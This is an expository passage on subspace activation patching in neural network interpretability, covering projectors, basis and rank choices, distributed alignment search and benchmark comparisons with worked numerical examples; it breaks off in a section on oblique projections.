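# Choosing the rank, projection and basis when replacing part of a neural network's activation

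## How part of an activation is replaced by a projection

Subspace activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. The experimenter runs a network on two inputs, copies part of an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis about the network predicts. The copied part is usually a linear subspace (a set of directions in the space of possible internal states), which a matrix called a projection picks out.

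A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a particular input, and an activation of d numbers is a vector h in d-dimensional space. Most of the experiments below concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token of the text (a word or a piece of a word), and every sublayer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In BERT-base, an early and fairly small transformer, the vector has 768 entries. A site is a place where the experimenter can intervene, such as the residual stream after layer 9 at the last token.

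### The counterfactual behind a swap

The simplest experiment copies the whole activation at a site. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter stores one component's activation during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The Colosseum sentence is the base, the input whose run the experimenter alters, and the Eiffel Tower sentence is the source, which supplies the replacement. Their activations at the site are h_b and h_s.

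Patching a whole activation can change many things at once, because a single activation can carry many things. For example, one hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers partly by computing whether the ones digits produce a carry. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the base "The sum of 27 and 64 is", with the answer 91 and a carry, and the source "The sum of 18 and 11 is", with the answer 29 and no carry. If the hypothesis is right, giving only the carry its value from the source should lower the base's tens digit by one, so the network should output 81. Neither input leads to 81 in an ordinary run, so that output would be informative, unlike 29, which is the source's own answer.

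### The swap formula

To ask this question of a network, the experimenter needs a way to separate the part of an activation that carries the variable from the rest. Let P be a d × d matrix that extracts this part. Any activation then splits into two pieces,

h = Ph + (I − P)h,

where I is the identity matrix. Take the extracted piece from the source and the remainder from the base:

h' = (I − P)h_b + Ph_s.

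Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the form that most papers use:

h' = h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

The network continues its usual computation from h'. P acts only on the difference between the two activations, so whatever they have in common cancels before P is applied.

P has to be a projector, a matrix with P² = P, so that applying it twice does the same as applying it once. Applying P to the patched activation gives Ph' = (P − P²)h_b + P²h_s, which reduces to Ph_s if P² = P. Similarly, (I − P)h' reduces to (I − P)h_b. The patched activation therefore has exactly the source's component and exactly the base's remainder. Without this property the swap is partial or exaggerated. For example, P = ½I gives the midpoint of the two activations. Some methods deliberately allow such swaps. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) presents a way to match hypothesised variables to sites without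 gradient training. Its final intervention adds up weighted changes from several subspaces and multiplies the total by an adjustable strength. Such a combination is generally not a projector, even though each of its components is.

Two subspaces, the range and the kernel, determine a projector P. The range is the set of all vectors Px. Since h' − h_b = P(h_s − h_b), every change the swap can make to the base activation lies in the range. The kernel is the set of vectors x for which Px = 0, so two sources that differ only by a kernel vector produce the same patched activation. The rank k is the dimension of the range, and the kernel has the remaining d − k dimensions. Every activation is the sum of one range vector and one kernel vector in exactly one way. The rank of a projector also equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which gives a quick check on a matrix released with a paper.

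The usual construction begins with k perpendicular directions of unit length. Place them as columns in a d × k matrix Q, so that QᵀQ = I. Then Qᵀh lists the k coordinates of h along these directions, and a further multiplication by Q turns the coordinates back into a d-dimensional vector. The projector is therefore

P = QQᵀ.

The matrix P = QQᵀ satisfies P² = P, because QQᵀQQᵀ = Q(QᵀQ)Qᵀ = QQᵀ. Its range is the span of the columns of Q, and its kernel is the set of vectors perpendicular to those columns, so P is an orthogonal projection. Oblique projectors, whose kernel is not perpendicular to the range, obey the same swap formula. With a single direction v, the formula becomes h' = h_b + (vᵀh_s − vᵀh_b)v, which moves the base activation along v by the difference between the two activations' components along v.

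### A swap with numbers

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the hypothesised variable lies along v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a unit vector. Let h_b = (1, 2, 3) and h_s = (8, 3, −1). The projector is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

with diagonal sum 1, as a rank of one requires. The base reads 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along v, and the source reads 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.2. The difference is 5, so the swap adds 5v = (3, 4, 0) to the base:

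h' = (4, 6, 3).

The patched activation's component along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, the same as the source's. Its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.4, the same as the base's, and the third neuron keeps its value of 3. The second neuron becomes 6, although it was 2 in the base run and 3 in the source run. A swap that is exact along the directions it replaces can therefore give individual neurons values that neither input produced.

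The formula has two extreme cases. With P = 0, the rank is zero, the kernel is the whole space, and h' = h_b, so the intervention has no effect. With P = I, the rank is d, the kernel contains only the zero vector, and h' = h_s, here (8, 3, −1). This second case is whole-activation patching, which is still used alongside the finer method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) searches for subspaces behind a model's choice between "he", "she" and "they", but in one later step it copies the entire residual stream vector from source to base with no trained rotation. In the addition example, a full copy would move the carry along with everything else in the activation. If all the information about the sum had to pass through the patched site, the network would give the source's answer, 29.

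### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the modern form of the technique, called distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier work swapped groups of neurons and searched by brute force for the group that matched a variable. Geiger and colleagues argued for searching over directions instead, because a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other variables.

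The motivating example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes logical "and". Its first layer rotates the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1.8. The hidden activation is (−0.34, 0.94) on the base input (false, true) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source input (true, true). If the network stores its first input as a separate variable, copying that variable from the source should change the base's output to "true". Copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation in both activations, copy the first coordinate, and reapply the rotation, the base's activation becomes (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the output changes to "true". The network does store its first input as a separate variable, but in a basis that isn't aligned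 with its neurons.

The DAS recipe has the same steps in any number of dimensions. Rotate both activations with an orthogonal d × d matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base by those of the source, and rotate back with R⁻¹, which for an orthogonal matrix equals Rᵀ. To see that this is the swap formula, let S be the diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. The mixed coordinates are (I − S)Rh_b + SRh_s, or equally Rh_b + SR(h_s − h_b). Rotating back gives

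h' = h_b + RᵀSR(h_s − h_b).

S keeps only the first k rows of R. If Q has these rows as its columns, RᵀSR equals QQᵀ. In the three-dimensional example, R has the rows (0.6, 0.8, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rotated base is (2.2, 0.4, 3) and the rotated source is (7.2, −4.6, −1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (7.2, 0.4, 3), and rotating back gives (4, 6, 3), as before.

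Sutter and colleagues replace R in the derivation with an arbitrary invertible matrix Φ and call this change of coordinates an alignment map. Replacing the first coordinate then adds ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩w to the base, where r is the first row of Φ and w is the first column of Φ⁻¹. For a rotation, the inverse is the transpose, so r and w are the same vector and the result reduces to the one-dimensional formula. For other maps, r and w can differ, which can make the projector oblique.

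DAS finds R by training. The experimenter fixes a site and a value of k, writes down the hypothesised algorithm, and draws many pairs of inputs. For each pair the algorithm supplies the correct counterfactual answer, such as 81 for the sums above. The network runs on the base with the swap in place, and the loss is

L(R) = sum over pairs (b, s) of CrossEntropy(network's output on b after the swap from s, algorithm's output on b with the variable's value from s).

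Cross-entropy is small when the network gives high probability to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, under a parameterisation that keeps R orthogonal at every step. The network's own weights stay frozen, because training them could create the variable instead of finding it. For an algorithm with several variables, DAS assigns each one its own block of rotated coordinates, so a single swap can fill different blocks from different sources.

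### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and colleagues score the result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted output) / (number of swaps tested).

Papers differ slightly in what they count as the network's output. For language models, Chang and colleagues require the predicted token to have the highest score of all tokens, whereas Trinley and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the candidate pronouns.

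In one of the 2023 paper's tasks, hierarchical equality, a network is given four objects w, x, y and z and must decide whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. The hypothesis was that the network computes the two equalities and then compares them. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best group of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60, and the neuron-aligned version of a learned rotation reached 0.73. These figures are the best of three random seeds and were measured on the training pairs, so they are a better guide to what the search can achieve than to results on new inputs.

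An IIA also needs a baseline, because even P = 0, which replaces nothing, gives the right output on every pair for which the algorithm predicts no change, provided that the network solves the task. A larger space also gives the search more ways to raise IIA. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at the chance level of 50%. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a high IIA as support for a correspondence on the pairs tested, not as proof that the network implements the algorithm.

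### The same formula in current work

Papers from 2026 still use the 2023 operation, often unchanged. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on questions such as "what is six months after August?". In one of their tests, the base question is about two months after April and the source question is about six months after October. If the swap moves only the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October. For the starting month, IIA was close to 100% immediately before the feed-forward sublayer of layer 18 and about 80 points lower immediately after it. They infer that this sublayer uses up the month in computing a sum.

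*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) takes the source activation from a different model run on the same tokens. The two models are an original and a version of it after reinforcement learning. Replacing an 8-dimensional subspace in the retrained model with the original's values lowered accuracy by 0.167. Replacing a random subspace of the same dimension changed accuracy by only 0.006, so the size of the subspace alone does not explain the drop.

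Notation is the main obstacle to reading these papers together. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) stores the basis in the rows of a matrix, while most others use columns. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) keeps the full rotation and swaps one block of coordinates, and it uses "clean" to mean the base input.

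| Work | Base activation | Source activation | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues | act_B | act_A | VVᵀ |
| *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* | f(x) | f(x̃) | UᵀU |
| *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* | h_cln | h_crp | RᵀSR, where S selects one block |
| Feucht and colleagues | h_o | h_c | RRᵀ |
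| Chang and colleagues | h(x^b) | h(x^s) | WWᵀ |

### What the formula leaves open

The swap formula holds for every projector, so an experimenter must choose one. Part of that choice is which basis to build the projector's range from. The candidates Chang and colleagues list include single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and directions learned by DAS. The choice changes the resulting activation. In the three-neuron example, swapping only the first neuron gives (8, 2, 3), while swapping along v gives (4, 6, 3).

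Many projections share the same range, so specifying a projection also requires choosing its kernel. A k-dimensional range takes k(d − k) numbers to specify, and the kernel takes another k(d − k). An orthogonal projection fixes the kernel by making it perpendicular to the range. This is a geometric convention and does not guarantee that the network represents its other variables in the perpendicular directions.

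The rank k is the number of dimensions replaced. In the example, adding the third neuron's axis to the range raises k by one and changes the result from (4, 6, 3) to (4, 6, −1), so whatever the third neuron encodes now comes from the source as well. Geiger and colleagues set k by hand before training, Feucht and colleagues tried every value up to 8 or 16 depending on the task, and Trinley and colleagues used a variant of DAS that learns k together with the rotation.

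## Choosing a basis, and when the choice changes nothing

A k-dimensional subspace has infinitely many orthonormal bases when k is at least two, so two DAS runs that find the same subspace will usually return different basis vectors for it. Swapping the whole subspace gives the same result with either basis. The basis matters when an experimenter uses only part of the subspace or draws conclusions about single directions inside it.

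### Every orthonormal basis gives the same projector

Let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis of the subspace. Any other orthonormal basis of it has the form QR, where R is now a small k × k orthogonal matrix with RRᵀ = I. The projector built from the second basis is

(QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ.

The two bases therefore give the same patched activation for every base and source.

In the three-neuron example, the source minus the base is (7, 1, −4). Swapping the plane of the first two neurons adds (7, 1, 0) to the base, which gives (8, 3, 3). The vectors v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) span the same plane. In this basis, the difference has coordinates 5 and −5 in the plane, so the swap adds 5v = (3, 4, 0) and −5u = (4, −3, 0). These sum to (7, 1, 0), so the patched activation is again (8, 3, 3).

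A high IIA for a whole subspace is therefore no evidence about the individual axes inside it. The DAS loss depends on Q only through QQᵀ, so rotating the columns within the subspace doesn't change the loss. An orthonormal basis takes k(k − 1)/2 more numbers to specify than the subspace does. For k = 16, the loss leaves 120 numbers undetermined. Interpreting the first column of a trained DAS matrix requires a separate experiment on that column. To check whether two runs agree, one should compare their projectors, P₁ and P₂, instead of their columns. The trace of P₁P₂ is k if the two k-dimensional subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

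### Columns that are not orthonormal

The formula QQᵀ works only if QᵀQ = I. Experimenters often collect directions that aren't orthogonal, such as the weight vectors of several probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from an activation), and a common error is to put them into the formula unchanged.

The unit vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) span the whole plane, so swapping their span should copy the entire two-dimensional activation. If A has these vectors as its columns, AAᵀ has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). When the source minus the base is (1, 0), this matrix adds (1.36, 0.48) to the base. The first entry overshoots the source by 0.36, and the second entry changes although the two activations agreed there. The difference has a component of 1 along a₁ and 0.6 along a₂, and AAᵀ adds both in full, which counts the overlap between a₁ and a₂ twice.

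The correct orthogonal projector for any set of linearly independent columns is

P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

Here, multiplying the difference by Aᵀ gives (1, 0.6), and multiplying that by (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects the coefficients to (1, 0). The swap then adds a₁ and no a₂, which gives the correct change, (1, 0).

For two unit vectors with inner product c, AAᵀ multiplies the difference by 1 + c along a₁ + a₂ and by 1 − c along a₁ − a₂. These factors are 1.6 and 0.4 in the example. Even small overlaps can produce a large factor when there are many vectors. With sixteen unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all 0.1, the factor along their sum is 2.5, so the activation moves far past the source in that direction.

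Checking whether AᵀA = I, or whether P² = P, reveals this error, but checking the diagonal sum of AAᵀ does not, because that sum is k for any k unit vectors (here 1.36 + 0.64 = 2). One repair is to orthonormalise the columns first. Subtracting from a₂ its component along a₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which normalises to (0, 1), and the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the identity. The corrected formula, A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, doesn't need this step. Replacing A by AM, for any invertible k × k matrix M, leaves it unchanged because the factors of M cancel.

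### Swapping directions one after another

An experimenter with two overlapping directions might swap along one of them and then swap the result along the other. This generally differs from swapping their span jointly, and the result can depend on the order. For a base of (0, 0), a source of (1, 0) and the same a₁ and a₂:

| Procedure | Patched activation |
|---|---|
| Joint swap of the span | (1, 0) |
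| Swap along a₁, then along a₂ | (1, 0) |
| Swap along a₂, then along a₁ | (1, 0.48) |
| Both changes computed from the original difference and added (AAᵀ) | (1.36, 0.48) |

In the third row, the first swap moves the base to (0.36, 0.48), which matches the source's component of 0.6 along a₂. The second swap raises the first entry to 1, which changes the component along a₂ to 0.984. The component along the last direction swapped always matches the source, but a later swap can change a component that an earlier one had matched. In this example, each repeat of the pair of swaps multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, so the sequence converges to the joint result.

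If P₁ and P₂ are the projectors onto a₁ and a₂, swapping along a₁ and then a₂ leaves a difference of (I − P₂)(I − P₁)(h_s − h_b) between the source and the patched activation. If the directions are perpendicular, P₂P₁ = 0, and the difference equals (I − P₁ − P₂)(h_s − h_b), the same as for a joint swap. An orthonormal basis is therefore convenient because its directions can be swapped in any order, even though it doesn't change the projector.

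### When the basis matters

**Swapping only some coordinates.** Let S be a diagonal matrix with a one for each coordinate to swap and a zero for the rest. The projector is then QSQᵀ. Rotating the basis by R changes it to QRSRᵀQᵀ, which is the same projector only if RSRᵀ = S. This is why swapping the first neuron and swapping along v gave different activations, although both directions lie in the same plane. Methods that learn a mask over coordinates, and thereby the rank, depend on the basis in the same way.

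**Interpreting single axes.** *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of swapping orthogonal parts add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole. Changing the basis can change how this total is divided among the axes. Suppose an output measure has gradient (3, 1) and the source differs from the base by (1, 1). Swapping the two neurons separately has effects of 3 and 1. Along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) the effects are 3.64 and 0.36, and along the two diagonals they are 4 and 0. All three pairs sum to 4, but one axis accounts for three quarters of the effect only in the first basis.

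Researchers sometimes standardise neurons before looking for a subspace. This changes which vectors are perpendicular. Suppose we double the first of two coordinates, project orthogonally onto the image of the line through (1, 1), and undo the doubling. A difference of (1, 0) then maps to (0.8, 0.8), whereas an orthogonal projection in the original coordinates gives (0.5, 0.5). The range is still the line through (1, 1), but the projection is oblique in the original coordinates. Whitening, which rescales along the directions of variation in the data, has a similar effect.

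**Training.** Two parameterisations can express exactly the same projectors and still lead gradient descent to different results, because the steps and any penalty on individual columns may differ. The rotation in DAS, for example, can be parameterised in different ways. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained only the k columns they wanted to swap instead of a full d × d rotation. This saves computation without excluding any subspace, because the basis of the remaining d − k directions doesn't affect the swap.

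### Where candidate bases come from

Methods for choosing a basis differ mainly in what the experimenter optimises. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the methods ranked by CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, all perform the same subspace swap and differ only in their choice of P. Some methods choose P using only the activations and perhaps their labels. DAS instead fits P to the swap's effect on the output.

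The neuron basis needs no fitting, but whether it suffices depends on the network and the intervention. In the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues' best neuron group reached an IIA of only 0.60. Chang and colleagues reported 0.9931 on the same task for their method on individual neurons, and 0.9967 for DAS. Their method can combine neurons with adjustable weights and strength, so it has more freedom than a plain swap of a neuron group.

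Principal components are perpendicular and require no labels, but a direction with large variance may have little influence on the output. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, replaced variance with relevance to an image classifier's prediction. For an activation a, a vector c describing the model's response to changes in a, and an orthonormal basis U, their relevance score is

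(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc) = aᵀUUᵀc.

This score depends on U only through the projector, so maximising it also finds a subspace without fixing the axes inside it.

Probes and differences of class means use labels such as singular and plural. A probe's weight vector separates the classes well, but the network may not use that direction. With several classes, the resulting vectors usually overlap and need the correction above.

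A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. There are usually more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Let f(h) be the feature values, D the matrix of feature directions, and m a mask with a one for each feature to swap. Mueller and colleagues added the base's reconstruction error back after the swap, which gives

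h' = h_b + D(m ∘ (f(h_s) − f(h_b))),

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. This is not generally a projection. The encoder f is nonlinear, so encoding h' again need not return the values that the experimenter inserted. Even swapping every feature doesn't reproduce h_s exactly, because the base's reconstruction error remains.

### Splitting an activation without labels

None of these methods determines which directions belong together. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* uses neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) to divide the whole activation into perpendicular subspaces, without specifying any variable in advance.

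The idea relies on some features being mutually exclusive. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob, so the two features can share a small subspace without interfering. Features that often occur together interfere less in perpendicular subspaces. If a proposed subspace contains just one group of exclusive features, the activations projected into it lie near a few lines, and each activation has a close neighbour. If the subspace mixes several groups, the projected activations are more spread out.

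NDM therefore trains an orthogonal matrix, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. It starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two of them if their mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, stays above a threshold. Because the distance is Euclidean, rotating the coordinates within a block does not change it. NDM therefore produces candidate subspaces but, like DAS, does not determine the axes within them.

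A toy network stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. NDM separated the groups almost perfectly into two 6-dimensional subspaces.

GPT-2 Small was a harder test because earlier work had located some of the information it uses. The five tests covered facts such as the previous token and the subject's position in the sentence. For each fact, the researchers swapped the subspaces one at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the effects were. The coefficient is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and near 1 when one subspace accounts for almost all of the effect. The averages below include versions that adjust for each subspace's dimension or variance.

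| Basis divided into subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Clustered SAE features | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

All methods used the subspace sizes that NDM had found, so size alone can't explain the ranking. However, the NDM figures come from the hyperparameters that did best on these tests, which probably makes NDM look better than it is. Clustered SAE features also had the higher unadjusted value in two of the five tests. A concentrated effect is weaker evidence than a correct counterfactual answer, because it doesn't show that the subspace contains only the intended variable.

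A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and more than 500 prompts that contradict a known fact. A typical prompt falsely states that Max Planck's Nobel Prize was for literature, then names him again in an unfinished sentence about the prize. The model can complete the sentence by copying "Literature" from the text or by recalling "Physics" from training. Without any swap, it gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. In one source prompt, an invented name replaced both mentions of Planck, which removed the fact the model could recall. Swapping in a 256-dimensional subspace from that source at every token position raised the share of answers from the text to 100%. In another source prompt, only the first mention was replaced, which broke the link to the false sentence. Swapping in the same subspace from this source did not change the share of "Physics" answers. A different subspace,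 with 64 dimensions, mattered mainly for copying from the text. This is good evidence that the division into subspaces separates the two influences on the answer, although the detailed mechanism in this model is unknown.

### The MIB comparison

MIB compares several of these bases on the same tasks. In its multiple-choice task (MCQA), the prompt contains a statement that a box is brown, a question about its colour, and four labelled options. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its label. If the source's correct option is fourth, swapping the position variable should produce the base's fourth label, while swapping the answer variable should produce the source's correct label.

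ARC (Easy) applies the same two variables to school science questions. The addition task tests for a carry, and RAVEL's questions are about a city's continent, country or language. Mueller and colleagues used the counterfactual answers to train a mask over each fixed basis (neurons, principal components and SAE features). The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Scores are IIA percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

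| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, position | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, position | Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, position | Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| MCQA, answer | Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
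| MCQA, answer | Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| MCQA, answer | Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| ARC, position | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC, position | Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC, answer | Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC, answer | Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
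| Addition, carry | Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL, continent | Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| RAVEL, country | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
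| RAVEL, language | Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL, language | Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except the carry in Gemma. Neurons score higher than SAE features in all 16 rows where both have a score, and higher than principal components in 16 of 18. Mueller and colleagues suspect that principal components do poorly on MCQA because they were computed from only about 100 examples.

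The best-layer scores for the answer variable are much less informative. Patching the whole activation scores 99 or 100 on this variable because the last layer's activation at the last token already determines the next token. The carry is also a poor test of the bases. Llama's carry subspace appeared to work when the sources differed only in the carry, but it failed with random sources. Mueller and colleagues think it may have contained the tens digit of the answer instead. The carry scores differ between published versions of MIB, and the table gives those that Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, could reproduce from the released code.

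In a fifth task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The score is the squared error in a predicted output difference, so lower is better. For the subject's position, the errors were 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for neurons, 2.24 for principal components and 2.45 for the best choice of whole attention-head outputs. For the subject's name, they were 2.08, 2.35, 2.33 and 2.82, in the same order.

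Later submissions raised some of the scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a version of DAS with an extra nonlinear network active only during training. On Llama, it raised the RAVEL averages from 75 to 83 for continent, 58 to 70 for country and 63 to 72 for language. They caution that such a flexible method might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces an unsupervised method that decomposes activations by their local geometry and selects components with the same kind of mask. On MCQA and RAVEL, it consistently beat the unsupervised baselines and was often competitive with the supervised ones.

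### Which comparisons hold the rank equal

The MIB table doesn't compare bases at equal rank. Its DAS subspaces had 16 dimensions for the position and the carry, half of the residual stream's dimensions for the answer, and an eighth of them for RAVEL. Training didn't penalize the size of the masks, so it could select any number of neurons, components or features. A gap between DAS and masked neurons may therefore reflect the rank as well as the basis. DAS can also learn any subspace of its given rank, whereas a mask can only select from fixed directions.

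Muratore and Mathis also tested a random subspace with the same rank as DAS at each site. Its average IIA was 33% for the position, 26% for the carry, and between 7% and 19% for the answer, depending on the task and model. DAS scored far higher for the position and the answer, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain those scores. But for Gemma's carry, DAS scored only five points higher than the random subspace.

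They also compared DAS with principal components at equal rank, but in a steering experiment instead of a swap. For the MCQA position at layer 17 of Gemma, they trained a controller to produce a requested answer by moving the activation within a fixed subspace. The controller succeeded on 81.7% of requests in the DAS subspace, 83.9% in the principal-component subspace and 34.2% in a random one. DAS didn't show the large advantage over principal components that it has in the MIB table, but this experiment covered only one variable at one site, and steering doesn't require the subspace to match a source activation.

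## Orthogonal and oblique projections onto the same subspace

Two swaps with the same range can produce different results if their kernels differ, because the kernel determines which differences between source and base the swap ignores. With an oblique projection, the experimenter must specify those differences instead of defaulting to the ones perpendicular to the range.

### Read and write directions

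Let the columns of a d × k matrix A span the range, and let the columns of a second d × k matrix B be the directions along which to measure activations. If BᵀA is invertible, the projector is

P = A(BᵀA)⁻¹Bᵀ.

A swap multiplies the difference h_s − h_b by Bᵀ to get k measurements, multiplies these by (BᵀA)⁻¹ to get coefficients, and adds the columns of A, weighted by those coefficients, to the base. The columns of A are therefore the write directions and those of B the read directions. The factor (BᵀA)⁻¹ ensures that P leaves any difference already in its range unchanged, since A(BᵀA)⁻¹BᵀAc = Ac for every c. The same cancellation shows that P² = P. The kernel of P consists of all vectors perpendicular to every read direction.

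P depends only on the spans of A and B. If the spans are equal, P is the orthogonal projector A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ from the previous section; otherwise it is oblique.

To compare all projectors with the same range, choose orthonormal write directions Q and scale the read directions so that BᵀQ = I. Then B = Q + N, where the columns of N are perpendicular to the range, and

P = QQᵀ + QNᵀ.

The first term is the orthogonal projection, and the second is a correction that depends on the part of the difference outside the range. If the source and base differ only within the range, the correction is zero and every choice of N gives the same patched activation.

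### Two variables with overlapping directions

Suppose a site with two neurons stores two variables as h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂, where u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.5, 0.866) are unit vectors 60° apart. The base has values (1, 1), so h_b = (1.5, 0.866). The source has values (3, −1), so h_s = (2.5, −0.866). Copying only the first variable from the source into the base should give values (3, 1), which correspond to the activation (3.5, 0.866).

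An orthogonal swap along u₁ changes the first variable by the wrong amount because u₂ has a component of 0.5 along u₁. Projecting onto u₁ therefore measures x₁ + 0.5x₂ instead of x₁. The measured value is 1.5 for the base and 2.5 for the source, so the swap adds 1 to the first variable instead of 2, and the patched values are (2, 1).

Measuring x₁ alone requires a direction perpendicular to u₂. The vector b₁ = (1, −0.577) satisfies b₁ᵀu₁ = 1 and b₁ᵀu₂ = 0, so its dot product with the activation equals x₁, which is 1 for the base and 3 for the source. An orthogonal swap along b₁ sets x₁ correctly. However, b₁ equals 1.333u₁ − 0.667u₂, so adding a multiple of it also changes x₂, and the patched values are (3, 0).

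The oblique swap uses b₁ to measure the difference and changes the activation along u₁. Its projector is P = u₁b₁ᵀ, with rows (1, −0.577) and (0, 0). The measured difference is 2, so the swap adds 2u₁, which gives the target.

| Swap | Read direction | Write direction | Patched activation | Patched values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal along u₁ | u₁ | u₁ | (2.5, 0.866) | (2, 1) |
| Orthogonal along b₁ | b₁ | b₁ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
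| Oblique | b₁ | u₁ | (3.5, 0.866) | (3, 1) |

Common methods for finding a direction can give either u₁ or b₁. If the second variable is balanced across the classes of the first, the difference of class means points along u₁. A linear probe that predicts the first variable accurately regardless of the second must point along b₁. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector of a feature. They draw a similar example in which the features "cat" and "happy" overlap, but linear probes still recover both perfectly.

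### Why no orthogonal swap reaches the target

An orthogonal swap along a compromise direction, halfway between u₁ and b₁, gives values of about (2.58, 0.58), so both variables are wrong.

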